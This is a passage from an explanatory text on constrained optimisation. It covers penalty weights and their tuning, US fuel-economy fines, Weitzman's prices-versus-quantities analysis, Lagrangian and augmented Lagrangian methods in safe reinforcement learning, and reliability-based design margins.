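Longer steps do not help. With ρ = 100 and a step size of 0.4, a plate that starts at 5 mm reaches 3.8 mm after six steps, as before. The penalty's slope there is so steep that the next step takes the plate up to 19.6 mm. The plate then takes 79 steps to return to 3.8 mm, and the cycle repeats.

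With several variables, a large weight makes the total steep across the boundary but leaves it shallow along the boundary. Mathematicians call such a problem *ill-conditioned*. In the two-variable example from *Constrained Optimization*, the greatest curvature is about 6 times the least when ρ = 1 and about 365 times the least when ρ = 1,000. At the higher weight, even the longest stable step covers only about half a percent of the remaining distance in the shallow direction.

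A logarithmic barrier requires steps as short as a quadratic penalty does when both stop the plate at the same distance from the limit. In both cases, the curvature of the total at the stopping point is λ divided by that distance, so stopping 0.02 mm from the limit gives a curvature of 25.

Lanzillotta and colleagues prove a related result for training on random samples of the data. Under their assumptions, increasing the weight of a quadratic penalty shrinks the stable step size and raises their bound on the number of steps.

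Users can reduce the difficulty by starting with a small weight and raising it in stages, starting each run from the previous result. Methods that use curvature can do much better than plain gradient descent. *Constrained Optimization* describes a composite wing designed with an approximate form of Newton's method, which adjusts each step to the curvature. Each stage of the penalty method needed only about five structural analyses, whether the design had 13 variables or 146. Using curvature this way is much less practical for a large neural network, because a full table of curvatures has one entry for every pair of parameters. Augmented Lagrangian methods, which add an estimate of the multiplier to the penalised objective, can get close to the limit with a moderate weight.

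## What the penalty weight buys and why it is hard to choose

A linear penalty keeps the plate at 4 mm only if the penalty weight ρ is above 0.5, because each millimetre of steel costs 0.5. The weight is the penalty added per unit of violation, so the optimiser breaks the limit whenever a unit of violation reduces the rest of the objective by more than ρ.

A quadratic penalty grows faster as the violation increases. When the plate is v millimetres too thin, thinning it further raises the penalty by 2ρv per millimetre. With ρ = 1, this rate reaches 0.5 at 3.75 mm, where the optimiser stopped thinning the plate.

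To choose ρ well, a designer therefore needs at least a rough idea of the multiplier λ, usually before solving the problem. The weight is even harder to guess because its value depends on the units. For the plate, it converts length into money, so when the unit changes from millimetres to metres, a linear weight of 0.6 per millimetre becomes 600 per metre, and a quadratic weight of 1 per square millimetre becomes 1,000,000 per square metre.

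### The fuel-economy fine

*Constrained Optimization* uses the American fuel-economy law, which set rising yearly targets, to introduce penalties. The fine for missing a target let companies follow the timetable approximately. The chapter argues that a single target for 1985 would have worked less well, because carmakers would have ignored it for years, then rushed their designs and pressed for a delay.

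The chapter puts the fine under the Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) programme at $50 per car for each 0.1 mile per gallon below target, which must be too high. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs the programme, and its *Summary of CAFE Fines Collected* (2012) lists a total fine of $45 for one company in model year 1986, less than the minimum for a single car at the chapter's rate. *Corporate Average Fuel Economy Penalties*, a timeline from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP), gives a rate of $5.50 in 2019. At that rate, a carmaker whose fleet averaged 2 miles per gallon below its target owed $110 per car.

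The fines for model years 1983 to 2010 came to $818.7 million, of which Mercedes-Benz, including its years as part of DaimlerChrysler, paid about $333 million and BMW about $245 million. BMW paid for every model year from 1987 to 2006. Volvo, Jaguar and Porsche also paid repeatedly, but General Motors, Ford, Toyota and Honda do not appear among the payers. All these companies faced the same fine per tenth of a mile per gallon of shortfall, but a maker of large luxury cars probably had to spend more to improve by a tenth than a company that also sold many small ones.

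Larger carmakers paid fines later. NHTSA fined General Motors $128.2 million for model years 2016 and 2017. In a statement printed in Motor1.com's *GM, Stellantis Fined $363M For Failing To Meet US Fuel Economy Standards*, the company listed "payment of civil penalties" among the ways it might comply with the rules. Shepardson reported for Reuters that Chrysler's parent company, Stellantis, paid $190.6 million for shortfalls in model years 2019 and 2020. Harvard EELP attributes such choices to profits on less efficient vehicles, which are large enough for carmakers to absorb the fines.

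NHTSA moved to raise the rate to $14 in 2016. After six years of lawsuits and reversals, the agency decided to apply the increase from model year 2019. In July 2025, Congress cut the maximum fine to zero, but the standards stayed in force, according to the law firm Sidley Austin's *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties*. NHTSA told carmakers that they would owe nothing for model years from 2022 onwards.

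In an optimisation problem, a limit with a penalty weight of zero has no effect on the answer. In September 2026, NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026) also changed the limit, resetting the fuel economy standards for model years 2022 to 2031. The agency now expects an average of 34.9 miles per gallon by 2031, down from an earlier projection of 50.4, according to CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* (2026).

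### Trade-off curves

A *trade-off curve* shows the lowest possible cost at each level of violation, or at each level of the constrained quantity. Its steepness at the limit is the multiplier λ. A plate that is v millimetres too thin costs 2 − 0.5v, so the curve is a straight line with a steepness of 0.5.

The four-bar truss has a more typical curve. At each level of sag, the lightest truss has equal areas in all four bars. Its weight is then 4.732 times that area and its sag is 28.39 divided by the area, which gives:

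weight of truss = 134.4 / sag

This holds until the sag reaches about 3.96, where a stress limit becomes active. The curve drops steeply at first and then flattens. At the sag limit of 3, its steepness is 134.4/9, or 14.93, which is the multiplier from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions.

Suppose the engineer drops the sag limit and instead minimises the truss's weight plus ρ times its sag. The minimum is where the steepness of the curve of weight against sag equals ρ, at a sag of √(134.4/ρ).

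| Penalty weight ρ | Sag | Weight of truss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.67 | 36.7 |
| 14.93 | 3.00 | 44.8 |
| 20 | 2.59 | 51.8 |
| 30 | 2.12 | 63.5 |
| 40 | 1.83 | 73.3 |

Only a penalty weight of 14.93 gives a sag of 3. If the customer tightened the limit to 2.5, the engineer would need a weight of 21.5. More generally, Ramirez and colleagues prove that for convex problems, the best allowed design also minimises the weighted sum if the weights equal the multipliers.

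This guarantee is of little use for the plate. The weighted sum has a constant slope of 0.5 − ρ, so it has no minimum unless ρ = 0.5, in which case every thickness minimises it.

The difference comes from the shapes of the two trade-off curves. All designs with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose steepness is ρ. Minimising the sum slides this line towards lower cost and lower violation for as long as it still touches the curve. The truss's curve bows towards the low-cost, low-sag corner, so for any ρ the line last touches it at a single point. The plate's curve is straight, so the line either lies along it or keeps sliding without end.

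### A limit that no fixed weight can reach

Some trade-off curves bow away from that corner, and then a weighted sum can miss the best design whatever its weight. Ramirez and colleagues show this with an example adapted from two blog posts by Degrave and Korshunova:

minimise cos(x) subject to sin(x) ≤ ε, with x between 0 and π/2

As x increases, the cost cos(x) falls and the constrained quantity sin(x) rises, so the best allowed point is on the limit. For ε = 0.5, this point is x = π/6, where the cost is 0.866 and the multiplier is 0.577. The weighted sum is cos(x) + ρ sin(x).

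| x | cos(x) | sin(x) | Sum with ρ = 0.577 | Sum with ρ = 1 | Sum with ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| π/6 | 0.866 | 0.5 | 1.155 | 1.366 | 1.866 |
| π/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.577 | 1 | 2 |

The graph of the sum is an arch for every weight, so its lowest point is always at one end of the range. If ρ is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin(x) is twice the limit. If ρ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which satisfies the limit but has the highest possible cost. If ρ is exactly 1, the sum is the same at both ends.

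Setting ρ equal to the multiplier does not help. The weighted sum then has zero slope at π/6, as the first Karush-Kuhn-Tucker condition requires, but it peaks there, so the best allowed design has the worst weighted sum of all.

*A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) shows that no choice of weights reaches the parts of a trade-off curve that bulge towards worse values of both objectives. The curve here is a quarter circle that bulges this way along its whole length. The paper also shows that evenly spaced weights can give very unevenly spaced designs, even on a well-behaved curve. In the truss, for example, raising ρ from 10 to 20 reduces the sag by 1.07, but raising it from 30 to 40 reduces it by only 0.28.

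In the cosine example, moving from the limit at π/6 to π/2 lowers the cost by 0.866 and adds 0.5 of violation, a reduction of 1.732 per unit of violation. With a linear violation penalty and a weight above 1.732, the lowest total is at exactly π/6. With a weight between 0.577 and 1.732, small violations raise the total but the largest one, at π/2, lowers it, so π/6 is only a local minimum. Even with a weight above 1.732, gradient descent can get stuck at π/2 if it starts close to it.

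### Finding a weight by trial and error

When designers do not know the multiplier, they usually try a weight, look at the result and try again. Ramirez and colleagues measured how long this takes for a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They wanted the network to use no more than half of its connections, so they added a penalty to the training objective equal to a fixed weight times the number of connections in use.

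The search started with one weight that was too low and one that was too high. It then used bisection, repeatedly trying the midpoint between the closest known weights on either side of the target. The midpoints were on a logarithmic scale because the weights ranged over a factor of a thousand.

| Run | Weight | Connections in use |
|---|---|---|
| Low starting weight | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| High starting weight | 1 | 25.3% |
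| Bisection step 1 | 0.0316 | 68.1% |
| Bisection step 2 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| Bisection step 3 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| Bisection step 4 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| Bisection step 5 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

They accepted the fifth step as close enough, although it is half a point over the limit. The search took seven training runs of about eight minutes each, or roughly an hour in total, but the same procedure would take months for a network that takes weeks to train. Methods that adjust the weight during training can avoid most of these repeated runs.

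The experiment provides less evidence about the harm from a poorly chosen weight. Ramirez and colleagues warn that removing too many connections hurts performance, but accuracy on the training images was at least 99.96% in every run, including the one that kept only a quarter of the connections.

The other tuning experiment shows a clearer drawback. A simple classifier had to sort 200 points, 100 from each of two classes, while assigning at least 70% of them to class 0. This requirement forces at least 40 mistakes, so the best possible accuracy is 80%. Out of 19 positive weights between 0.0001 and 100, only one gave a useful compromise. A weight of 1 put 50.5% of the points in class 0, and a weight of 4.6 put 99.75% there. The weight between them, 2.15, put 76% there, overshooting the requirement, and accuracy fell to 74%.

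Both experiments had only one constraint. When there are several, each needs its own weight, and changing one weight can alter the effect of the others. A weight that works for one network or dataset may also fail on another, because the right weight depends on the scale of the objective and the constraint.

### The crash rates behind published driving rewards

Choosing a weight by trial and error can also produce a trade-off that nobody would defend. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from experience to maximise a numerical reward. A reward for driving typically adds points for progress or speed and subtracts points for a collision, so the collision penalty determines how much progress offsets a crash.

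Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications and examined ten of them in detail. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total reward for three trips: one that reaches its destination, one that goes well until a crash halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking place. Almost anyone would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash. Seven of the nine reward functions rank the crash higher. (One of the seven was for a racing video game, where a crash matters less.)

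Under the reward that Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka designed for city driving, a car travelling at 5 metres per second earns about 5 points every tenth of a second and loses 10 points if it crashes. A crash therefore cancels out about two tenths of a second of driving. On a 125-metre trip, a car that stays parked scores −50, one that crashes scores 601.5 and one that arrives safely scores 1,225. Arriving safely scores highest, but setting off scores higher than staying parked even if a crash is certain.

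The other two reward functions rank the parked car above the crash. For these, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. One of them, by Isele and colleagues, gives 1 point for crossing an intersection and takes away 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. The estimated totals are 0.8 for a successful crossing, −1 for staying parked and −10.1 for a crash halfway.

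A successful crossing therefore scores 1.8 points more than staying put, and a crash scores 9.1 points less. Driving breaks even with staying put at about five successful crossings per crash (9.1/1.8). Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so under this reward function driving breaks even at one crash every 0.11 km. Under the other reward function, by Cai and colleagues, it breaks even at one crash every 1.02 km.

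Knox and colleagues compared these rates with a rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 in the United States. Under even the strictest reward function, a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as these drivers would be acceptable. The figures depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, but the gap is so large that other reasonable assumptions are unlikely to change the conclusion. A trained car may crash much less often than its reward function would allow.

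Raising the penalty can stop a program from learning to drive. Suppose the car at the intersection should stay put unless it can drive 100,000 km per crash. That distance is 5 million crossings, each worth 1.8 points more than staying put, so the collision penalty would have to rise from 10 points to about 9 million. A beginner program that crashes often would then learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen and suggest starting with a better driving program, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

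All eight of the research teams that described how they designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the trained car drove satisfactorily. This process selects a weight that suits a particular learning algorithm and length of training, without requiring anyone to decide how many crashes are acceptable.

### When a price is better than a limit

Economists have a theory of when to set a price and when to set a limit. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman considered a regulator who wants firms to produce the right amount of something beneficial, such as clean air. The regulator must choose a price or a quantity before knowing exactly what production will cost the firms. The firms know their costs and use that knowledge to decide how to respond to a price.

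Let c be the rate at which the cost of one more unit rises as the quantity grows, and b the rate at which the benefit of one more unit falls. Suppose each unit costs θ more than the regulator expected. The ideal quantity then falls by θ/(b + c).

- With a fixed quantity, nothing changes, so firms produce too much. The loss is θ²/(2(b + c)).
- With a fixed price, firms reduce the quantity by θ/c, which is too much of a reduction. The loss is θ²b²/(2c²(b + c)).

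Subtracting the loss under the price from the loss under the quantity, and averaging over the possible errors, gives the advantage of the price:

Δ = σ²(c − b)/(2c²)

Here σ² is the variance of θ, which measures how uncertain the regulator is about costs. The price is better if c > b, and the fixed quantity if b > c. For example, with σ² = 1, b = 1 and c = 2, the price is better by 0.125. Swapping b and c makes the fixed quantity better by 0.5.

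A designer who chooses a penalty weight before knowing the multiplier is in much the same position as this regulator. The plate is an extreme case because each extra millimetre of steel costs the same. This makes c zero, so a small error in the price would change the thickness without limit. As c approaches zero in Weitzman's formula, the advantage of the fixed quantity grows without bound, provided b stays above zero.

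Under the formula, a price works better than a limit when each unit of violation does about the same harm. One more gallon of petrol probably does nearly as much damage as the last, so b is small. A limit suits a phone's memory budget, where even a small excess does the full harm.

Weitzman's formula treats the cost and benefit curves as nearly straight around the expected optimum, and it assumes that errors about costs are unrelated to errors about benefits. His price also applies to every unit, like a weighted-sum penalty. The fuel-economy fine combined a limit with a price charged only for falling short of it. The fine caps what a company has to spend on each tenth of a mile per gallon, since the company can pay the fine instead.

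### Preferences and requirements

When a requirement is only a preference, such as a wish for a smaller network, the designer wants the trade-off that a penalty allows. A hard limit of 50% would rule out a network that uses 50.5% of its connections, even though it is hardly worse than one that uses 50%. Ramirez and colleagues also concede that moderate tuning often gives acceptable results, and that methods built for constraints can be harder to run. A formal constraint also doesn't guarantee compliance in use, because a model that satisfies it on the training data may violate it on new data.

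Knox and colleagues argue that a good objective for driving should trade fuel against collisions, since both matter. If the weights are right, the cost of fuel will have almost no effect on the number of collisions, because avoiding a collision is worth far more than the fuel.

One proposal is to express every outcome in money, so that the weights come from evidence about what people will pay. The US Department of Transportation, for example, used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020 when weighing small changes in the risk of death. Other people can check and dispute such a figure much more easily than a weight that someone adjusted until a simulated car drove well.

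Even a well-chosen weight can fail if the units it multiplies are not equally valuable. Suppose a reward is proportional to the fraction of the route a car completes. A car that always stops halfway then earns the same average reward as one that finishes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues say they would much prefer the second car for their own commutes.

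## Methods that adjust the weight until the limit is met

A *Lagrangian method* adjusts the penalty weight while it solves the problem. The designer states the limit, and the program raises the weight while the design breaks the limit and lowers it while the design is strictly within it. If the process settles, the final weight is the Lagrange multiplier λ, so the designer does not need to know λ in advance.

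### Raising and lowering the multiplier

The *Lagrangian* is the cost plus λ times the constraint function:

L(x, λ) = f(x) + λg(x)

For a fixed λ, this is a weighted-sum penalty. The method alternates between two steps:

1. Change the design x to lower the Lagrangian at the current λ.
2. Update the multiplier: new λ = max(0, λ + α × g(x)).

The number α is a step size. The weight λ rises when the design breaks the limit (g(x) > 0) and falls, though never below zero, when the design has slack (g(x) < 0).

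The plate whose repairs cost 2/x has a total cost of 0.5x + 2/x. For any λ below 0.5, the Lagrangian is lowest at x = √(2/(0.5 − λ)). The table starts from λ = 0 and uses α = 0.1.

| Updates so far | λ | Best thickness for this λ (mm) | g(x) = 4 − x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 2.58 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 0.342 | 3.56 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.386 | 4.19 | −0.19 |
| 4 | 0.367 | 3.88 | 0.12 |
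| 5 | 0.379 | 4.07 | −0.07 |
| 6 | 0.372 | 3.96 | 0.04 |

Each error is about 0.6 times as large as the one before, and the process settles at λ = 0.375 and a thickness of 4 mm. With α = 0.05, the thickness rises to 4 mm without overshooting it. With α above 0.125, the swings do not die out.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier λ as "a learned price of constraint violation". Unlike a fixed weight, the multiplier adjusts when the cost changes. If the cost of steel rises from 0.5 to 0.8 per millimetre, λ settles at 0.675 and the plate is still 4 mm thick.

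The plate also ends up no thicker than 4 mm. After three updates it was 4.19 mm thick, which is allowed, but the slack lowered λ and the next plate was thinner. The method meets the stated limit and leaves no slack, as long as removing the slack improves the objective. If repairs cost 18/x, however, the best plate is 6 mm thick, so λ falls to zero and the slack remains. A manufacturer who would feel safer with 4.5 mm has to state 4.5 mm as the limit.

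### Why the multiplier oscillates

Finding the best design for every new λ would take far too long for a neural network, so in practice the program takes one gradient descent step on the design, updates λ once and repeats.

Suppose it does this for the original plate, which costs 0.5x, with a descent step size of 0.4 and α = 0.1. A plate that starts at 5 mm thins to 4 mm while λ stays at zero, then keeps thinning because λ has only begun to rise. When λ reaches its correct value of 0.5, the plate is about 3 mm thick. That is still too thin, so λ keeps rising and the plate thickens to about 5 mm. The thickness swings between 3 mm and 5 mm forever, and each cycle takes about 31 steps.

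The swings persist because the plate's cost is a straight line, which provides no damping. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) builds on a 1988 analysis by John Platt and Alan Barr, in which upward curvature in the Lagrangian damps the swings as friction damps a pendulum. In the cosine example, where no fixed weight reached the limit, the Lagrangian curves downwards, and Ramirez and colleagues note that the plain method oscillates without settling.

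### The augmented Lagrangian

One remedy is to supply the missing curvature with a quadratic penalty. The *augmented Lagrangian* contains both terms:

f(x) + λg(x) + ρg(x)²

(For a limit of the form g(x) ≤ 0, the two added terms give way to a constant once the design is far enough inside the feasible region, where λ + 2ρg(x) is negative.)

Where a quadratic penalty alone stops, 2ρg(x) is an estimate of λ. The method adds this estimate to the current value of λ:

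new λ = max(0, λ + 2ρg(x))

With ρ = 1 and λ = 0, the search for the original plate stops at 3.75 mm, as before. The violation is 0.25 mm, so the new λ is 0.5. The next search, with ρ still 1, stops at exactly 4 mm. One update is enough because the cost is linear. For the plate whose repairs cost 2/x, the first three searches stop at 3.819, 3.994 and 3.9998 mm.

In general, the remaining violation is roughly:

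g(x) ≈ (correct λ − current λ)/(2ρ)

A quadratic penalty can shrink the constraint violation only by raising the penalty weight ρ, which slows the search. The augmented Lagrangian can also shrink it by improving the multiplier estimate λ, so ρ can stay moderate. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* gives the example of minimising x₁ + x₂ on a circle, where the solution is (−1, −1). The quadratic penalty stops near (−1.1, −1.1). With the same weight and an estimate of 0.4 for a multiplier of size 0.5, the augmented Lagrangian stops near (−1.02, −1.02).

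The weight still has to exceed a threshold. In the chapter's other example, minimising −5x₁² + x₂² subject to x₁ = 1, a quadratic penalty with a weight of 11 put the minimum at x₁ = 11. With the correct multiplier, the same weight puts the minimum at exactly x₁ = 1. But if the multiplier starts at zero, the updates diverge for any weight below 20. With a weight of 30, successive searches give x₁ = 1.5, 0.75 and 1.125, so the error halves each time. Practical programs start with a moderate weight and raise it only when the violation does not shrink fast enough.

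The squared term also fixes the cosine example. Any ρ above about 0.77 adds enough upward curvature to turn the plain Lagrangian's local maximum at the best allowed point into a local minimum. Ramirez and colleagues used an equivalent update rule to solve the problem for eight limits from 0.1 to 0.8, and the search reached the true constrained optimum every time.

### Requiring 70% of predictions in one class

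Ramirez and colleagues also ran the adaptive method on the classifier that had to put at least 70% of the points in class 0. They reused the 19 fixed weights from that test as values of the step size α.

| | Fixed weight | Adaptive multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Number varied, from 0.0001 to 100 | Weight | Step size α |
| Settings with a useful result | 1 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Share in class 0 in those runs | 76% | 69.75% or 70% |
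| Accuracy in those runs | 74% | 80% or 80.25% |

The 15 successful step sizes run from about 0.002 to 100. The four step sizes below this range failed because the multiplier rose too slowly. The classifier started about 20 percentage points short of the requirement, so with α = 0.0001 the multiplier could reach only about 0.2 in 10,000 training steps. Even a fixed weight of 0.46 had no effect on the predictions. More training would probably have helped, whereas a fixed weight of 0.2 gives the wrong answer however long training lasts.

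The adaptive runs also show that the method stops almost exactly at the limit. The classifiers barely exceeded 70%, since each further point would have reduced accuracy. Three of the 15 ended slightly short, at 69.75%.

Another advantage of the multiplier update in this test is that it needs only the value of the constraint, so Ramirez and colleagues could use the real count of points in class 0. Gradient descent needs a smooth substitute, because the share of points in class 0 changes in jumps and has no useful slope. They used the classifier's average predicted probability of class 0 as the substitute, and a fixed weight acts only on that.

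Adjusting the multiplier added about 5% to the training time in this test and under 2% in their experiment on network size.

### Magnetic coils for fusion reactors

Stellarator designers face the same choice with many more limits. A stellarator is a fusion device that confines hot plasma with twisted magnetic coils. The coils must produce an accurate magnetic field and also be short, smoothly curved, far enough apart and able to withstand strong forces. *Efficient Computation of Stellarator Coils with an Augmented Lagrangian Optimization Method* (Gil, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that designers typically balance these requirements with 10 to 15 weights that they tune by hand.

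Gil and colleagues ran the standard method 20 times, with random weights close to values that had worked well before. Every run broke at least one limit. The three best runs broke only the limit on force, but by a wide margin. One run with an augmented Lagrangian met all the limits without any weight tuning. An expert who adjusted the weights after each run would presumably have done better than the random weights but needed more runs.

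An earlier team had run 8,500 optimisations on a supercomputer to map the trade-off between coil forces and field accuracy, and only about 41 of the designs lay on the trade-off curve. Gil and colleagues set force limits of 9, 10, 10.5 and 12 kilonewtons per metre and ran the augmented Lagrangian method once for each limit. All four designs lay on the curve, and each run took about 40 minutes on a single processor core.

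Many of the designs reach their limits or come close. Three reactor-sized designs with maximum coil lengths of 182, 203 and 243 metres ended up with coils of 182, 203 and 240 metres. But some limits had slack. In two other designs, the coils had to stay at least 1.5 metres from the plasma and ended up 1.91 and 1.59 metres away. The method pushes designs towards their limits less here than it does with the plate, because Gil and colleagues set the objective to zero and made field accuracy another constraint, so nothing pushed a design further once it met all the limits.

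### Constrained reinforcement learning

In *constrained reinforcement learning*, a program called an *agent* learns to maximise its reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit. The limit nearly always applies to the average cost per *episode*, which is one attempt at the task.

In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for testing such agents. The robots range from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. They earn rewards for reaching goals and incur costs for touching hazards. The hazards often lie between the robot and its goal, so a higher reward tends to bring a higher cost.

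Stooke and colleagues found that agents trained with the plain Lagrangian method overshot the cost limit or oscillated around it in most Safety Gym tasks. They recognised the pattern from control engineering. The plain method adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control, and so it tends to react late. For the same reason, the plate was at its thinnest just as λ reached the correct value.

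Their *PID Lagrangian* method adds two terms to this sum. The proportional term depends on the current violation and the derivative term on how fast the cost is rising:

λ = max(0, K_I × sum of violations + K_P × current violation + K_D × latest rise in cost)

Each of the three K values sets the strength of one term. In the earlier plate example, the thickness swung between 3 mm and 5 mm. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 1 makes the thickness dip to 3.62 mm and then return to 4 mm without overshooting. For a linear constraint like the plate's, adding this term is equivalent to using an augmented Lagrangian with ρ = 0.5.

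Stooke and colleagues also removed the oscillations by making the plain rule react much faster, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the agents earned less reward. The proportional term damped the oscillations while keeping the reward high.

#### How often agents cross the limit

Oscillation remains a problem. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured it on two driving tasks with four learning algorithms. They compared the plain and PID rules with their own controller, which starts with a looser limit, tightens it gradually and corrects for estimated outside disturbances. The table gives the range of averages across the eight combinations of task and algorithm.

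| Update rule | Share of training above the limit | Average size of violation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Lagrangian | 55–81% | 10–31 |
| PID Lagrangian | 45–73% | 7–27 |
| Zhang and colleagues' controller | 29–71% | 3–18 |

The new controller spent less time above the limit than the other two rules in all eight combinations, but in two of them it was still above the limit for more than two thirds of training. This would matter a great deal for a real robot that learns by driving, but less for one that trains in simulation before it is used.

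Zhang and colleagues also measured final performance on a simulated swimming robot. Two agents trained with PID ended with average costs of 22.4 and 21.3, just under the limit. Averages that close to the limit leave little room for ordinary variation, and the agents broke it 28% and 38% of the time. With the new controller, the average costs were 16.8 and 19.0, and the violation rates fell to 14% and 12%.

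No update rule is best in every setting. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues carried out 2,480 training runs on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. The best multiplier varied greatly between tasks, and whether the plain or the PID rule did better depended on the cost limit. They also point out that automatic updates don't guarantee that the agent will meet the limit. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes instability as a widely recognised problem even for methods with a single multiplier, and uses an augmented Lagrangian to reduce it.

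#### What an average allows in single episodes

An agent can meet a limit on average cost and still have some very bad episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of an agent with a limit of 25 that has no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its average cost is 10, well within the limit, although one episode in ten has a cost of four times the limit. The multiplier update depends only on the average, so λ would fall, reducing the penalty for high-cost behaviour.

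Tetteh and Fleming ran trained agents for 100 episodes each and compared the average cost over all 100 with the average over the worst ten. The table shows some of their results for a limit of 25. In the first three rows a point robot moves around hazards, and in the last two a running robot has to keep below a speed limit. SAC and TRPO are learning algorithms. CPO, or constrained policy optimisation, restricts each change to the agent instead of using a penalty weight.

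| Task | Method | Reward | Average cost | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | TRPO with Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| Reach a goal | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| Push an object | SAC with Lagrangian | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |
| Run (HalfCheetah) | SAC with Lagrangian | 3,255 | 308 | 597 |
| Run (Ant) | SAC with Lagrangian | 2,909 | 2.9 | 6.1 |

Several of the Lagrangian agents exceed the limit even on average, by a factor of 12 in the HalfCheetah task, while the one in the Ant task leaves most of its allowance unused. Lagrangian methods meet a limit and use all of it once they have settled, but reinforcement learning often stops before then. The agents in the second and third rows meet the limit on average, but their worst episodes reach three to six times the limit.

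*Saute RL* (2022) uses a different design, which can control cost in single episodes directly. It shows the agent how much of its cost allowance is left as each episode proceeds. On a task in which a car drives to a goal, a PID Lagrangian agent had an average cost of 13.7, but a tenth of its episodes had a cost of 48 or more. The agent that tracked its allowance had an average cost of 0.22 and no cost in at least 99% of episodes, and it scored similarly on the task.

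This does not work on every task. Tetteh and Fleming tried the same idea and three other kinds of stricter constraint on the goal-reaching task in the table. With all four, the reward collapsed before the worst episodes came within the limit. They suggest that an agent can control its worst episodes only if it can often finish the task safely, which their running robots could do and their robots among dense hazards mostly could not.

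On two of the running tasks, a much simpler change was enough to keep the worst tenth of episodes within the cost limit without a collapse in reward. Tetteh and Fleming trained ordinary Lagrangian agents with a limit below the real one, though they did only one training run per setting.

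## What happens when the boundary is measured wrongly

Setting a limit stricter than the real one, as Tetteh and Fleming did for their running robots, leaves a deliberate distance, or *margin*, between the design and the true boundary. The plate needs a margin too, because no factory makes every plate exactly to the thickness in the drawing.

Suppose the thickness of finished plates is normally distributed around the specified value, with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm. If the specified thickness is exactly the 4 mm minimum, half the plates are too thin, and this rises to more than 99% if it is 3.75 mm, where the search stopped under a quadratic penalty with a weight of 1.

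Each further active limit adds another way to fail. If a design sits exactly on five limits, with an even chance of meeting each and independent errors, it meets all five about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). The figure can be higher if the errors tend to occur together. According to *Reliability Optimal Design of B-pillar in Side Impact* (2016), optimising a car body for standard crash-test conditions, without allowing for variation in real crashes, often gives a design on the boundary that is not reliable enough.

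### Chance constraints

*Reliability-based design* replaces each limit with a *chance constraint*, which requires the limit to hold with at least a stated probability R:

P(g(x) ≤ 0) ≥ R

For the plate, this becomes a minimum on the specified thickness x:

x ≥ 4 + βσ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the thickness, and β is the *reliability index*, the number of standard deviations between the design and the limit. The required probability R determines β.

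| Reliability index β | Plates that are thick enough | Specified thickness (mm) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 4.10 | 2.05 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 4.20 | 2.10 |
| 3.09 | 99.9% | 4.31 | 2.15 |
| 4.75 | 99.9999% | 4.48 | 2.24 |

The cheapest design also lies on the boundary of the chance constraint. If the manufacturer asks for 99.9% reliability, the optimiser returns a plate that fails one time in a thousand, because a safer plate would cost more.

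If five independent limits must all hold 99.9% of the time, each one must hold 99.98% of the time. This raises the margin on each from 3.09 to 3.54 standard deviations.

These margins depend heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution. Most and Will's *Robust Design Optimization in industrial virtual product development* lists the margins, in standard deviations, that other distributions require.

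| Distribution | 1 failure in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.32 | 3.09 | 4.75 |
| Weibull | 2.67 | 3.66 | 5.88 |
| Rayleigh | 2.72 | 3.76 | 6.11 |
| Log-normal | 3.37 | 5.70 | 14.90 |

The distributions differ little at a failure rate of one in a hundred but enormously at one in a million. A designer can learn almost nothing about failures that rare from testing a hundred plates, and so has to assume a distribution. Most and Will suggest a margin of six standard deviations for a failure rate of one in a million, and a separate reliability calculation for any margin above three.

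A designer who knows only the average and the standard deviation can use Cantelli's inequality. Whatever the distribution, the chance of falling k or more standard deviations below the average is at most 1/(1 + k²). Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 2% therefore takes a margin of 7 standard deviations, compared with 2.05 if the distribution is normal.

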